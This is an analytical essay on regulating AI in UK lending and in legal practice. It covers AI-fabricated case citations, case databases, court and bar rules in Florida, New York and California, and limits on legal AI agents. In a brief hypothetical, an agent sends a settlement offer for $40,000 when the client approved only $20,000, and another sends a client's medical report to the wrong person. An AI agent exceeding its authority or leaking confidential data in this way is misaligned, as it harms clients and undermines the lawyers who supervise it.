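A hypothetical case shows where the duties are clear and where they are not. Suppose a lender uses an AI agent to read applicants' bank statements, decide whether they can afford a loan, and pay out up to £5,000 without human approval. An outside supplier updates the agent every month. In the lender's tests before launch, 2% of applications led to a loan the applicant could not afford. After the June update, the agent starts to count money from relatives as wages, and the figure rises to 5%. With 10,000 applications a month, the lender makes 300 more unaffordable loans each month. Nobody notices until borrowers miss payments in September, by which time the lender has made 900 extra unaffordable loans.

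The lender's responsibility is fairly clear, because it had to check that customers could afford their loans and can't hand that duty to a supplier. Borrowers can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service and may get compensation from the lender. The supplier owes borrowers nothing under the Consumer Duty, though the lender might be able to sue it for breach of contract.

The senior manager's position is harder to judge. To penalise the manager for failing to prevent the breach, the FCA must show that the lender broke a requirement and that the manager was responsible for that activity. It must also show that the manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it continuing. The manager can therefore be blameless even though the lender has to pay.

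It seems beyond dispute that the manager at least had to know that the agent changed every month and have somebody retest it. WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) describes a risk of enforcement where firms cannot show that they tested or oversaw a supplier's model, especially if they relied on the supplier's assurances about its quality. Mills likewise thinks that checking a high-risk system once is not enough. A manager who relied only on the pre-launch test would probably be in breach, and so would one who saw the missed payments in September and let the agent carry on.

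But how much testing is reasonable? Suppose the manager tested each update on a fresh sample of 200 past applications and blocked any update that produced nine or more unaffordable loans. The original version would produce four on average and would fail by chance about once in fifty tests. The June version would produce ten on average but would still pass about a third of the time. If the manager instead used 1,000 applications and blocked any update that produced 31 or more unaffordable loans, the June version would almost never pass.

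If it costs £10 to review each test application, the larger test costs an extra £96,000 a year. With the smaller test, the lender has another chance to catch a faulty update each month until September, so each faulty update leads to about 140 extra harmful loans on average. If each loan costs the borrower £400, the total harm is £56,000. So the larger test isn't worth the money if the supplier releases one such update a year, but it is if there are two. In the first year, the lender can't know which to expect.

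The manager can't tell from the phrase "reasonable steps" which test to choose. The FCA might accept the smaller test, but it would be judging that choice after learning about the 900 loans.

The manager also has to decide what to do about an update that fixes a security hole but makes lending decisions slightly worse. A small lender may be unable to make a large supplier disclose what it has changed. Perhaps a reasonable manager would then refuse to use that supplier, but if the FCA took this view, many small firms would lose access to the best models.

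Having an employee approve every loan instead of only observing would help only if the employee read the bank statements. An employee who read just the agent's summary would see the money from relatives listed as wages and have no reason to doubt it.

### More specific guidelines in Singapore

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which regulates the country's financial firms, has gone into more detail. In November 2025 it proposed guidelines on AI risk for all of them and invited comments until the end of January 2026. Under the proposal, a firm would keep an up-to-date list of its AI systems and rate each one by how much harm it could do, how complex it is, and how heavily the firm relies on it. The firm would then apply controls in proportion to the risk, including tests before launch, monitoring afterwards, human oversight, checks on suppliers and a process for managing changes. Guidelines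 of this kind are not binding law in Singapore, but the regulator considers how well a firm follows them when it assesses the firm's risk.

The lending manager would learn more from these guidelines than from "reasonable steps". Under them, a firm must deal with changes to a system and reliance on suppliers as separate subjects, so nobody could claim that a single test before launch was enough. But the manager still would not know whether to test 200 applications or 1,000, because each control is itself a standard, though a narrower one than "reasonable steps".

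The proposed controls also answer the argument about speed reasonably well. A list of systems and a process for managing changes do not depend on what the latest model can do, and both become more useful as models change faster. The cost is hardest on small firms, which is presumably why the proposal ties the controls to risk.

Britain already has something similar for some banks. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness, has published principles for managing the risks of models. They cover banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need, but not a small consumer lender like the one in the example.

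### When many firms use the same model

Under both the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime, regulators look at what a particular firm or manager did, so they can miss harm that arises only because many firms do the same thing.

Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of self-employed applicants who could afford a loan. If their mistakes are unrelated, an applicant who tries all five has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being refused by every one. If all five buy the same model and so wrongly refuse the same people, that chance rises to 1 in 10. Among 200,000 such applicants, the number refused by all five would rise from about two to 20,000.

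The contrast is exaggerated, because separate lenders already use similar credit records and make some of the same mistakes. But each lender wrongly refuses 10% of these applicants in both cases. If that was acceptable before, it is hard to see how any of the five has now breached its duty. No lender can tell from its own records that the applicants it turned away had nowhere else to go.

Mills identifies this kind of correlated behaviour as one of three risks that individual firms cannot control. The second is that a failure at one supplier could disrupt every firm that depends on it. Each firm's backup plan may be sensible, but the plans could fail together if they all involve switching to the same second supplier at the same time. The third is that regulators may not know which firms rely on which models, and so may not see the danger until a failure occurs.

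Customers' own agents could cause similar trouble. Mills suggests that if enough people let agents manage their savings, money might move continuously between banks as each agent looks for a better rate. Northern Rock's depositors had to queue in the street, but agents that read the same bad news could empty a bank's accounts within minutes, even if each acted sensibly for its own customer.

The **Critical Third Parties regime** lets regulators oversee services provided by suppliers, not just individual financial firms. The Treasury must first designate the supplier as one whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury Committee complained in January 2026 that the Treasury had not designated anyone in the regime's first year, and asked it to designate the main AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. Designation would help if a supplier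 failed, but it would do little for the self-employed borrowers, because their exclusion does not threaten financial stability. Mills recommends that the FCA consider asking the government to extend the regime beyond systemic problems.

Mills also recommends that the FCA use AI to search for patterns across firms, with human supervisors still deciding when to intervene. LawFuel reports that the FCA has begun to describe itself as becoming an "agentic regulator". Searching across firms could reveal that five lenders were refusing the same people, provided they all supplied good data in a comparable form. But the FCA would still need grounds to act against lenders that had each met their duties.

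## Were candour and competence enough to stop fabricated citations?

In the lending example, the senior manager could not tell how much testing "reasonable steps" required. Lawyers who cite a case know what is required of them, at least to the extent that everyone agrees the case has to exist. Even so, since 2023 American courts have dealt with hundreds of lawyers who relied on cases or quotations that an AI system had apparently made up.

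### From *Mata* to *Ayinde*

The first well-known example was *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline in a federal court in New York. One of the passenger's lawyers got precedents from ChatGPT, and a colleague signed the brief. Neither the airline's lawyers nor the judge could find seven of the cases it cited. When the judge ordered copies, the lawyer who had used ChatGPT asked it to summarise the cases instead of looking for them.

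In June 2023 the judge, Kevin Castel, fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He did not need a rule about AI, because Federal Rule 11 already required lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before signing a filing and to base their arguments on existing law or a serious case for changing it. "A fake opinion is not 'existing law'", Castel wrote, in a passage that Hicks quotes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026).

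The American Bar Association, whose model rules most states have adopted in some form, also relied on existing law. Its Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024 applied the duties of competence, confidentiality, communication, candour and supervision to generative AI. Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what their tool can and cannot do. How much they must check "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task", as quoted by Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. That standard leaves real doubt about how thoroughly a lawyer must check an AI summary of a long contract, for example, but hardly any that a lawyer must look up the cases they cite.

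In June 2025 the English High Court, in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), dealt with two such incidents together. In the first, a trainee barrister acting for a man who needed housing had cited five cases that did not exist. One had the reference number of a real decision about a charity's business rates. When the council's solicitor said he could not find them, the man's legal team dismissed the errors as "cosmetic".

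The second incident came from a claim for £89.4 million. The solicitor had relied on research by the client, who had used publicly available AI tools. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist, including one attributed to the judge who was reading it.

The court found no gap in the lawyers' duties, which false citations were likely to breach whether or not AI was involved. The barristers' and solicitors' regulators, the judiciary and the Bar Council had all published guidance by January 2024, but the court concluded that guidance on its own was "insufficient". It called for "practical and effective measures" from regulators and from the people who run law firms and barristers' chambers, and warned that in future cases it would ask what those leaders had done.

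The criticism applied partly to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which oversees solicitors in England and Wales. Its code forbids solicitors to mislead a court, requires a competent service, and makes them accountable for work that others do for them. The SRA relied on these duties to govern AI use and added a report in November 2023 warning that language models produce "highly plausible but incorrect results". A clearer code would probably not have stopped the solicitor in the £89.4 million case, who was "horrified" to learn what had happened. That reaction suggests the solicitor had the shared sense of acceptable conduct on which Breedon's defence of principles depends, but it could not help someone who did not know that anything was wrong. The SRA's weakness was that it relied on solicitors to read a warning and change how their offices worked.

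### What the case counts show

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about material made up by AI. It held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Quarterly cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools for the decline, and does not consider these errors a major problem.

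The fall may be smaller than it looks. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that the database held about 712 decisions in late December 2025. The 2026 quarters add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from earlier years if the quarters go by the date of the decision. In that case, Charlotin found about 230 of those older decisions during 2026, which raised the earlier total by a third. A similar rise would take the third quarter to about 500, more than the present figure for the first. Late additions will raise the first quarter too, but probably by less, because Charlotin has had longer to find those cases. The fourth quarter is on course for only about 200, so some of the decline is probably real.

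Most of the people who file invented cases are not lawyers. Vaquill downloaded the data on 12 October 2026 and counted 1,492 American entries, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to that date. The imbalance is greater in a British collection that the barrister Matthew Lee describes in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026). Of its 100 entries, 64 involve people without lawyers, 18 involve lawyers, and the rest are mixed or unclear.

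These are counts of decisions, so they leave out any fake that nobody noticed or that a judge chose not to mention. They include some cases that ended with only a warning. Charlotin includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, and Lee includes suspected and disputed incidents.

A count of incidents also doesn't measure the error rate. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* calculates about one documented incident for every 41,000 American cases filed since the start of 2023. Clio sells legal software, and its denominator includes a vast number of cases in which nobody wrote a brief, let alone used AI to write one. The rate among AI-assisted briefs must be higher, but nobody knows by how much.

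### Was the law unclear?

Almost nobody in these cases has argued that a lawyer may cite a nonexistent case. The trainee barrister in *Ayinde* came closest, arguing that the legal principles were sound and that real cases supported them. Someone compared this to a tin with the wrong label but the right contents, a comparison the court thought missed the point entirely.

Competence and candour cover different parts of the problem. Lawyers who never look up their citations are incompetent, whether or not they believe the cases are real. A breach of candour usually depends on what the lawyer knows. The American model rule forbids lawyers to knowingly make a false statement to a court, and English barristers must not mislead a court knowingly or recklessly. A lawyer who sincerely believes an invented case is real may therefore be careless without being dishonest.

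Candour matters more once somebody questions the citation. Vaquill notes that in *Mata*, Castel based his finding of bad faith on the lawyers' conscious avoidance of the truth and their misleading statements to the court. In 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. The Ninth Circuit, also a federal appeals court, made a similar remark when it suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months. These decisions give lawyers a good reason to own up quickly, which a rule about checking citations would not do by itself.

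So the law was clear enough, and the failures had other causes. One was that some lawyers didn't know AI was unreliable. In 2023 the lawyer in *Mata* could say with some plausibility that he had thought ChatGPT was a kind of search engine. By 2025 this was a poor excuse. The trainee in *Ayinde*, who denied using AI for research, told the court that she knew it was unreliable.

Another failure was that everyone relied on somebody else to check. The law centre that had hired the trainee did not look up barristers' citations, because nobody there had imagined that a barrister would cite a case that did not exist. Its chief executive did not tell staff to check them until after the scandal. In the £89.4 million claim, the solicitor trusted the client, and a barrister who saw the documents advised against the application without pointing out the fake citations.

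Whether fabricated citations were caught depended on who read them. The council in *Ayinde* had a solicitor who searched for the cases and wrote to complain. An opponent without a lawyer might not know where to search, and the judge may not have time to check.

Better models reduce the number of fabricated citations but may also make people less careful. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes a test of several models on about 100 legal drafting tasks, in which GPT-5.1, a model OpenAI has long since replaced, hallucinated 6.57% of its citations. If such errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations from that model has a 74% chance of containing at least one. A model that invents one citation in a thousand would reduce that chance to 2%. A lawyer who used it would find no fabricated citations in 49 briefs out of 50, and might well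 stop checking.

### What a specific rule can add

Clio concludes that lawyers probably do not need a new rule and should follow the ones they have. This fairly answers anyone who thinks the duty was unclear, but a rule that repeats a clear duty can still change how people behave and what a court can do if they break it.

A statement that takes effect on signing can remind lawyers at the right moment, because it applies to the brief they are filing, while an ethics opinion may be something they read two years ago. The benefit is easy to overestimate, because people sign standard statements without thinking. Signers in Florida already represented that they had read the document, which in theory should have prompted some of them to question unfamiliar cases.

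A single rule can also replace many. A lawyer who appears before ten judges with ten AI policies has to look up each policy and could easily miss one, even if every citation is genuine.

A specific rule may also make offenders easier to punish. Under Rule 11, a judge has to ask whether the lawyer's inquiry was reasonable, and an English court cannot find contempt without evidence that the lawyer knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it. Under a rule that cited cases must exist, the judge only has to check that they do. Penalties can still vary widely. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal in which the majority merely reminded a lawyer to "exercise care and diligence", while a dissenting judge wanted sanctions like those in other recent cases.

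The best reason for a specific rule is that it can also cover people who represent themselves. They have no licence to lose and owe no professional duty of competence, yet they account for about 59% of the American entries. The general rules on signing court papers usually bind them, but few are likely to have read those rules.

In a 2023 English tax appeal, which the High Court summarised in *Ayinde*, a taxpayer challenging a penalty relied on nine invented tribunal decisions that she said had come from "a friend in a solicitor's office". When the tribunal could not find them, she asked how it could be confident that the tax authority's cases were genuine. She had not known that anyone can read judgments free online. An instruction to find each case on a named website might have helped her, but a reference to professional standards would not have.

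Heavy fines are unlikely to stop fabricated citations by people without lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found that judges in New York's state courts were not imposing large fines on them. This leniency seems right, since many of them turn to AI because they cannot get a lawyer. But it means courts have to rely more on plain instructions and free checking tools, such as those Hicks describes from the Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes court records.

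### Disclosure, verification and results

American judges began by asking lawyers about their use of AI. Judge Brantley Starr of the federal court in northern Texas issued the first standing order on AI in 2023, and hundreds of judges have since issued orders or guidance, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025). Starr required lawyers to certify either that they would not use generative AI to draft filings or that a person would check its output against printed law reports or traditional legal databases. In October 2025 Judge Vernon Broderick of the federal court in Manhattan introduced a rule requiring parties to disclose any use of generative AI in preparing a filing and certify that they have independently reviewed it, according to a collection by the law firm Ropes & Gray.

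Disclosure shows a judge where to look for fakes and makes a later denial harder. But it becomes less useful as more people use AI, because a judge cannot use disclosures to pick out the risky briefs if nearly every brief has one. In a 2026 survey that Hicks cites, 96% of law firms' summer associates had used AI at work. When New York legislators proposed requiring an affidavit for papers drafted with AI, NYSBA's *Is This AI Rule Necessary?* examined how far the requirement would overlap with existing enforcement and how hard the technology was to define. People also cannot disclose AI use they do not know about. The solicitor in the £89.4 million claim could have truthfully declared that he had not used AI, because it was his client who had used it.

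Under Part 161, which took effect on 1 June 2026, lawyers in New York's state courts may use AI to prepare court papers without disclosing it, but must "carefully review" each paper, according to *The New York State Unified Court System Has Adopted a New Rule* (New York Unified Court System, 2026). They must also verify independently that it contains no invented cases, statutes or other false information (LexBlog, 2026). An attached model rule covers "every attorney or party" who uses AI to prepare a court paper, including people without lawyers. An analysis on Mondaq, a website for law firms' articles, describes Part 161 as putting into writing an accountability that lawyers already had.

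On 28 May 2026 the Supreme Court of Florida took a simpler approach in *In re Amendments* (2026) by changing Rule 2.515, which applies to everyone who signs a court filing, including people without a lawyer. From 15 June, the signer also represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The amended rule does not mention AI. Several of the state's local courts had required disclosure and certificates. The Supreme Court called their orders reasonable but objected to the "patchwork" they created. It barred local courts from imposing such requirements, though they may still teach people about AI and warn them about sanctions.

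| Requirement | When it applies | What the signer must do | Disclosure of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge Broderick's rule | Generative AI helped to prepare the filing | Certify an independent review | Required |
| New York's Part 161 | AI helped to prepare the filing | Review it carefully and verify it independently | Not required |
| Florida's Rule 2.515 | Always | Vouch that authorities exist and are accurately cited | Not required |

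Florida's wording is also stricter than it first appears. Signers vouch for the grounds of their argument only "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief", but they vouch for the authorities without that qualification. A careful lawyer misled by a faulty database would therefore seem to be in breach. The judge "may" impose sanctions after hearing from the signer, and would presumably excuse such an honest mistake, so reasonable care would still affect the penalty, though apparently not whether there was a breach.

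A rule about the result should last longer than a rule about the tool, partly because products change quickly. Starr's order named Google Bard as an example of generative AI, and Google dropped the name within a year. More seriously, the order treated traditional legal databases as the safe place to check AI's work, and their publishers have since added generative AI to them. Charlotin lists an April 2026 California decision in which a lawyer who had used an AI product from LexisNexis, one of the most established of those publishers, cited three invented cases.

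New York avoided naming products by adopting a very broad definition of AI. Pospis Law's *New York Courts' New Rule Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026) quotes it as covering machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for human-defined objectives. Read literally, it might cover an ordinary search engine's ranking of results. This does little harm, because New York requires of AI users only the care that every lawyer already owes, but the same definition would cause a lot of trouble in a rule that required disclosure.

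A rule about the tool is also harder to enforce. Vaquill found that the database recorded the tool only as "implied" or "unidentified" in 466 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers. The judge who first dealt with *Ayinde* could not determine whether the barrister had used AI, but would not have needed to under Florida's rule.

Florida also leaves the method of checking open, whereas California's new statute requires a personal check. That should keep Florida's rule useful for longer, but New York's instruction to verify is more likely to help someone who honestly believes an invented case is real. Florida's courts could still help such people by telling them how to check a citation.

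### Have sanctions or certificates reduced errors?

Fines and certificates did not end the problem. The number of American cases involving lawyers rose every year after *Mata*, even as hundreds of judges issued orders. Riana Pfefferkorn, who examined 114 such cases for Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, found in October 2025 that they persisted despite standing orders, ethics opinions and training. But the use of AI was also growing, and without the fines there might have been more cases. The recent fall is also hard to interpret. Charlotin attributes it largely to technology, but three years of embarrassing headlines may also have contributed.

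The penalties have mostly been modest. Of the 587 entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found 158 with a dollar figure above $1, with a median of $3,000. Only 116 entries recorded a professional sanction. Because offenders generally believe their citations are real, a fine probably works mainly by persuading other lawyers who read about it to check theirs, and this effect may weaken as such stories accumulate.

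Certificates have the same limitation as other standard statements. The Fifth Circuit considered requiring one from every lawyer and decided against it. The Ninth Circuit ordered one firm that it had punished to certify its filings for two years, which at least limits the requirement to people with a record of errors.

Researchers could study the effect of Florida's rule change by drawing random samples of filings from before and after June 2026, running the citations through a checking program, and comparing the results with those from states that kept their old rules. Counting judges' decisions would not be good enough, because a new power to punish false citations may lead judges to write about more of them.

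### Real cases, false descriptions

A rule on whether authorities exist covers only some of the errors lawyers make in citing them. In the £89.4 million claim, such a rule would have caught the 18 invented cases. The other 27 citations were to real cases, but many of those cases did not contain the words attributed to them or did not support the argument. In *Ayinde*, the barrister also told the court that a statute "requires" councils to provide temporary housing during a review, when the word in the statute is "may".

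Errors of this kind seem to be growing more prominent. The Fifth Circuit observed in February 2026 that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or false statements of law, as Calvert reports in *A Ceaseless Struggle* (2026). In a Delaware dispute, *Leiske v. Kidd*, the defendants complained that a brief contained fabricated quotations. Opposing counsel admitted using AI to revise it without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected version the next day. The new version removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases, according to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026).

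It is unclear whether a case described in this way is "accurately cited" under Florida's rule. If the phrase covers only names, dates and page numbers, the Delaware lawyers' correction would satisfy it. If it also covers what the case decided, a judge will often have to settle a real disagreement, because good lawyers constantly argue about what a precedent means and stretch it as far as they honestly can. A fixed rule against every inaccurate description would punish some of that ordinary advocacy. Competence and candour suit these cases better, since a judge can ask whether anybody read the decision and whether the lawyer still believed the description after the other side challenged it.

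## Can specific rules for lawyers keep up with AI agents?

A lawyer can check a citation before filing the document that contains it. But an AI agent may email the other side, accept a hearing date or copy a client's file into another program before the lawyer sees anything. To address this problem, California's State Bar has been rewriting its comments on lawyers' general duties, and the state legislature has passed Senate Bill 574, which contains more specific requirements.

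### How California's draft became less strict

In August 2025 an officer of the California Supreme Court wrote to the State Bar on the court's behalf. The court wanted lawyers throughout the state to know about the State Bar's 2023 guidance on AI. It directed the State Bar to consider moving the principles into the official comments on the rules of conduct, and to consider adding advice on agents. *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* (Mohebbi and Brewer, 2026) reproduces the letter.

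The State Bar of California's ethics committee approved a first draft of the *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in March 2026 and a second in June. The table compares the March draft with the version the State Bar put out for comment in the summer.

| Duty | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | "Independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" | Exercise professional judgment about all aspects of the use; verify authorities cited to clients and other parties |
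| Communication | Inform the client if the technology creates a significant risk or materially affects the work | Evaluate what the client needs to know about the technology |
| Confidentiality | Treat exposing information to AI as revealing it if there is a "material risk" of misuse | The same, but with a "substantial risk" and a list of factors to consider |
| Candour to the court | Verify that authorities exist and are not misstated or taken out of context | No change |
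| Supervision | Make reasonable efforts to set AI policies, and instruct staff | No change |

The March comment on competence was close to a rule. A lawyer who asked a language model for twenty possible arguments and used one would have had to verify the other nineteen too. LawNext's headline, *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026), reflects that reading. The June version still firmly requires lawyers to verify cited authorities, where people can mostly agree on what a mistake is, and leaves the rest to professional judgment.

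The committee made these changes in response to public comments. Morris (2026), in *Supplemental Public Comment*, for example, supported applying existing duties to AI but asked for clearer wording on communication and confidentiality. The committee clarified the confidentiality wording, under which lawyers would now consider whether the provider keeps the data or trains models on it, how secure the system is, and who might gain access. It also raised the threshold for a violation, as Bloomberg Law's *California Bar Revises AI Ethics Proposals After Public Feedback* (2026) reported. The communication wording became, if anything, less clear. The March draft required lawyers to inform the client in stated circumstances, while the June draft requires them to work out whether they need to.

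The simpler explanation for the change to competence is probably that language models produce far more text than lawyers use, and verifying all of it would be expensive and mostly pointless.

The comment on candour remained unchanged, although it is less precise than it looks. Whether a case exists is a question of fact, but lawyers often argue about whether a quotation is out of context. *Comments on California's proposed AI rule*, by Midpage, which sells AI tools to lawyers, predicts that California's choice will influence other courts and regulators.

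None of this wording is final. The State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page lists another round of comments, which closes on 12 January 2027. The state's Supreme Court would then have to adopt the proposals for them to take effect.

### What would the lawyer review?

Suppose an agent handles a request for evidence in a lawsuit. It goes through the client's 5,000 emails in 250 batches, decides which are relevant, removes any that contain confidential legal advice, and drafts the response. It selects 200 emails to hand over and rejects the other 4,800.

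If the decisions on each batch count as "output", the March draft would have required the lawyer to check them all. At 30 seconds an email, that would take about 42 hours, so the agent would save almost no time. If only the finished response counts, the lawyer could read just the 200 selected emails, which would take an hour and 40 minutes. That would catch confidential advice about to go to the other side, but not a relevant email among the 4,800 the agent left out.

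The lawyer might therefore also read a random sample of 300 rejected emails, which takes another two and a half hours. If 1% of the 4,800 rejections were mistakes, the sample has about a 95% chance of containing at least one. But if a single email decides the case, the sample has only a 6% chance of including it. The lawyer would do better to search the messages of the people most involved in the dispute, which requires knowing something about the dispute.

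The June draft allows this kind of choice, because "all aspects" of the use includes how the lawyer instructs the agent and which results the lawyer examines. It doesn't settle how large the sample should be, just as "reasonable steps" didn't for the manager at the lender. Lawyers at least have some shared practice to draw on, since American judges have accepted software that sorts documents for lawsuits since about 2012, and sampling is a common way to check it.

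They have much less experience with agents that send messages. An agent's email offering $40,000 to settle a claim can be accurate in every detail even though the client approved only $20,000. By the time the lawyer reads the agent's log the next morning, the other side may already have accepted. The lawyer has to review the email before it goes out or limit in advance what the agent can offer.

### Agents in the guidance but not in the comments

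The State Bar dealt with agents mainly in its Practical Guidance, which its trustees updated in May 2026. The working group behind the guidance had watched live demonstrations of agents. The guidance's main principle is that the more autonomy lawyers give an agent, the more closely they must supervise it. They need to know when the agent can act without a prompt and which data it can reach, and to reassess it as updates change what it does. These are standards rather than specific rules, but they direct lawyers' attention to the right things.

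Some of the guidance is much firmer. Lawyers must not let an AI system file documents by itself, communicate with a court or make representations for them, or let an agent send client information outside the firm without safeguards and human review. Kaplow's argument about frequency supports fixed rules for steps like these. The agent in the example makes thousands of decisions about emails but produces only one response, so approving that response before it goes out takes little time compared with the rest of the work.

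Elsewhere the guidance is as broad as the wording the committee abandoned. It makes lawyers responsible for reviewing and approving "all outputs, decisions, advice, and filings". A lawyer who reads this alongside the June draft could reasonably wonder whether the agent's decision on each of the 4,800 rejected emails needs approval after all.

Daily Journal's *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI* criticises the committee because the proposed comments never use the term "agentic AI", although the court had asked about it. The article apparently comes from Steno, a company that sells services to lawyers. The criticism is partly right. The court wanted principles in the comments because lawyers might not know the guidance, yet the committee left agentic AI, the least familiar material, to the guidance. However, a comment covering every aspect of a lawyer's use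 of technology applies to agents even if it doesn't name them. It suits them better than the March draft did, because much of what an agent does is action that produces no output to verify.

According to Mohebbi and Brewer, the committee holds that comments and guidance are enough until AI raises issues that the existing rules don't adequately address. It accepts that the rules themselves may eventually need to change.

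### Where Senate Bill 574 fits badly

Senate Bill 574 takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires lawyers to take reasonable steps to verify AI output and to disclose AI use to the court. It also sets a rule on citations and restricts what lawyers may delegate to AI and what data they may enter into it.

The ban on delegating "the practice of law" to generative AI is one of the statute's vaguest provisions. California's courts have long counted drafting contracts as the practice of law, so read literally, the ban would stop an agent from drafting a lease. But the statute also regulates attorneys who use AI "to assist in the practice of law", so it must allow some of this work. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks AI can help with research, drafting and correspondence as long as attorneys remain responsible for the legal judgment (Carolino, 2026, *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’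 generative AI use*). Farella Braun + Martel expects the ban to do little to deter lawyers from using AI as a tool (*SB 574 Advances*, 2026). If these firms are right, judges and disciplinary bodies will decide case by case when assistance becomes delegation. The ban would then be a broad standard that gives lawyers little help in deciding how long to let an agent work alone.

The limits on data are more like a rule. Attorneys may not enter confidential or personal identifying information into a generative AI system unless only they and people they have authorised can access it, and those people are obliged to protect the information. The bill once covered only "public" systems, but the successive versions on CalMatters show that legislators later struck out that word, so the test is now who has access. This change was sensible because the access test will outlast today's division between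 public and private products.

The data rule is over-inclusive in at least one respect because it has no exception for consent. A client who wants cheap help and doesn't mind the risk cannot allow the lawyer to put a confidential letter into an ordinary consumer chatbot, though the State Bar's guidance would permit it with informed consent. The statute's list of identifying information also includes parties' addresses, which often appear in public court papers. The phrase "other nonpublic information" suggests that legislators meant only private details, but a cautious lawyer may not want to rely on that reading.

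The rule may miss the most important cases involving agents, because it applies to information that the lawyer enters. If a lawyer gives an agent standing access to the office's email, the agent collects the information itself, and it is unclear whether the lawyer has entered anything. The agent might then attach one client's medical report to a message for another client. The report has gone to a person's inbox, not into an AI system, so the lawyer's general duty of confidentiality has to cover the disclosure. The duty to verify has a similar gap, because it concerns the accuracy of outputs, and an agent can make an unauthorised settlement offer without stating anything inaccurate.

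Holland & Knight noted that the citation rule covers citations taken from an earlier brief. Even if a colleague verified a standard paragraph last week, an attorney responsible for the new filing has to verify its citations again. The rule also doesn't define "citations", so it may extend to the hundreds of references to exhibits in a long brief. Legislators relaxed the rule slightly at the end. Farella Braun + Martel point out that the final text requires verification by "an" attorney responsible for the filing, where it previously said "the" attorney. A junior lawyer who shares that responsibility can therefore probably do the checking, but even a careful paralegal still can't. The change weakens the firm's earlier objection about cost.

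The rule refers only to attorneys, so it also seems to miss people without lawyers, who cite most of the invented cases.

Enforcement may be weaker than the wording suggests. A lawyer who withdraws or corrects a filing within 21 days of receiving a formal challenge can avoid sanctions under this part of the code, even when the judge raised the problem. A lawyer who checks nothing and waits to be caught may therefore lose little except the judge's trust. In Calfee and Craswell's model, a clear rule depends on a penalty, and the grace period removes most of that penalty. Disciplinary bodies can still act, and in April 2026 the State Bar publicised three disciplinary matters about AI misuse and fabricated legal authorities.

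The statute requires lawyers who use generative AI to disclose it to the court "for all documents submitted to the court", with no minimum amount of use. A lawyer who used AI to shorten one sentence apparently must make the same disclosure as one whose agent researched and wrote the entire brief. Neither has to describe what the AI did or how anyone checked it, which is what a judge would want to know about an agent.

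The same clause then requires lawyers to "consider whether to disclose" AI use in content for the public, which is odd because such content is not a large part of most lawyers' work. The phrase appears in Standard 10.80, which applies to California's judges, and an earlier version of the bill followed that standard almost item by item, according to an Assembly committee's analysis from July 2026. Posner expected this kind of copying from legislatures.

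These faults are less serious because the statute expressly preserves the attorney's duty of reasonable competence and diligence, which still covers whatever the specific provisions miss. Nothing similar fixes the over-inclusive provisions, because a lawyer can't excuse breaking a fixed ban by showing that they acted carefully.

### Tasks that agents may never do

The California legislature chose to ban arbitrators from delegating "any part" of their decision-making to generative AI, even if both parties want it. The American Arbitration Association, which has an AI arbitrator, opposed the bill. A human authorises each outcome the AI proposes, but a person who starts from an AI draft has arguably delegated part of the decision-making.

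Under a proposed advisory opinion from the Florida Bar, lawyers' AI agents could never take depositions (questioning witnesses under oath before trial), negotiate claims, or do anything that requires an attorney's own judgment. Robert (2026), in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*, reported on 3 December that an ethics committee would vote on the proposal the following week. If the committee approved it, the bar's governors would probably take a final vote in the spring.

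The proposal uses calendar management as an example of a routine task that can create risks. An agent that manages a lawyer's calendar might direct other agents to read the lawyer's emails, record and transcribe meetings, notify attendees and draft agendas. Under the opinion, clients should know when they are communicating with an AI program and when an agent is recording their conversations with their lawyer. Lawyers should also warn clients that what they type into an outside company's AI tool may not be privileged, so an opponent might be able to demand it.

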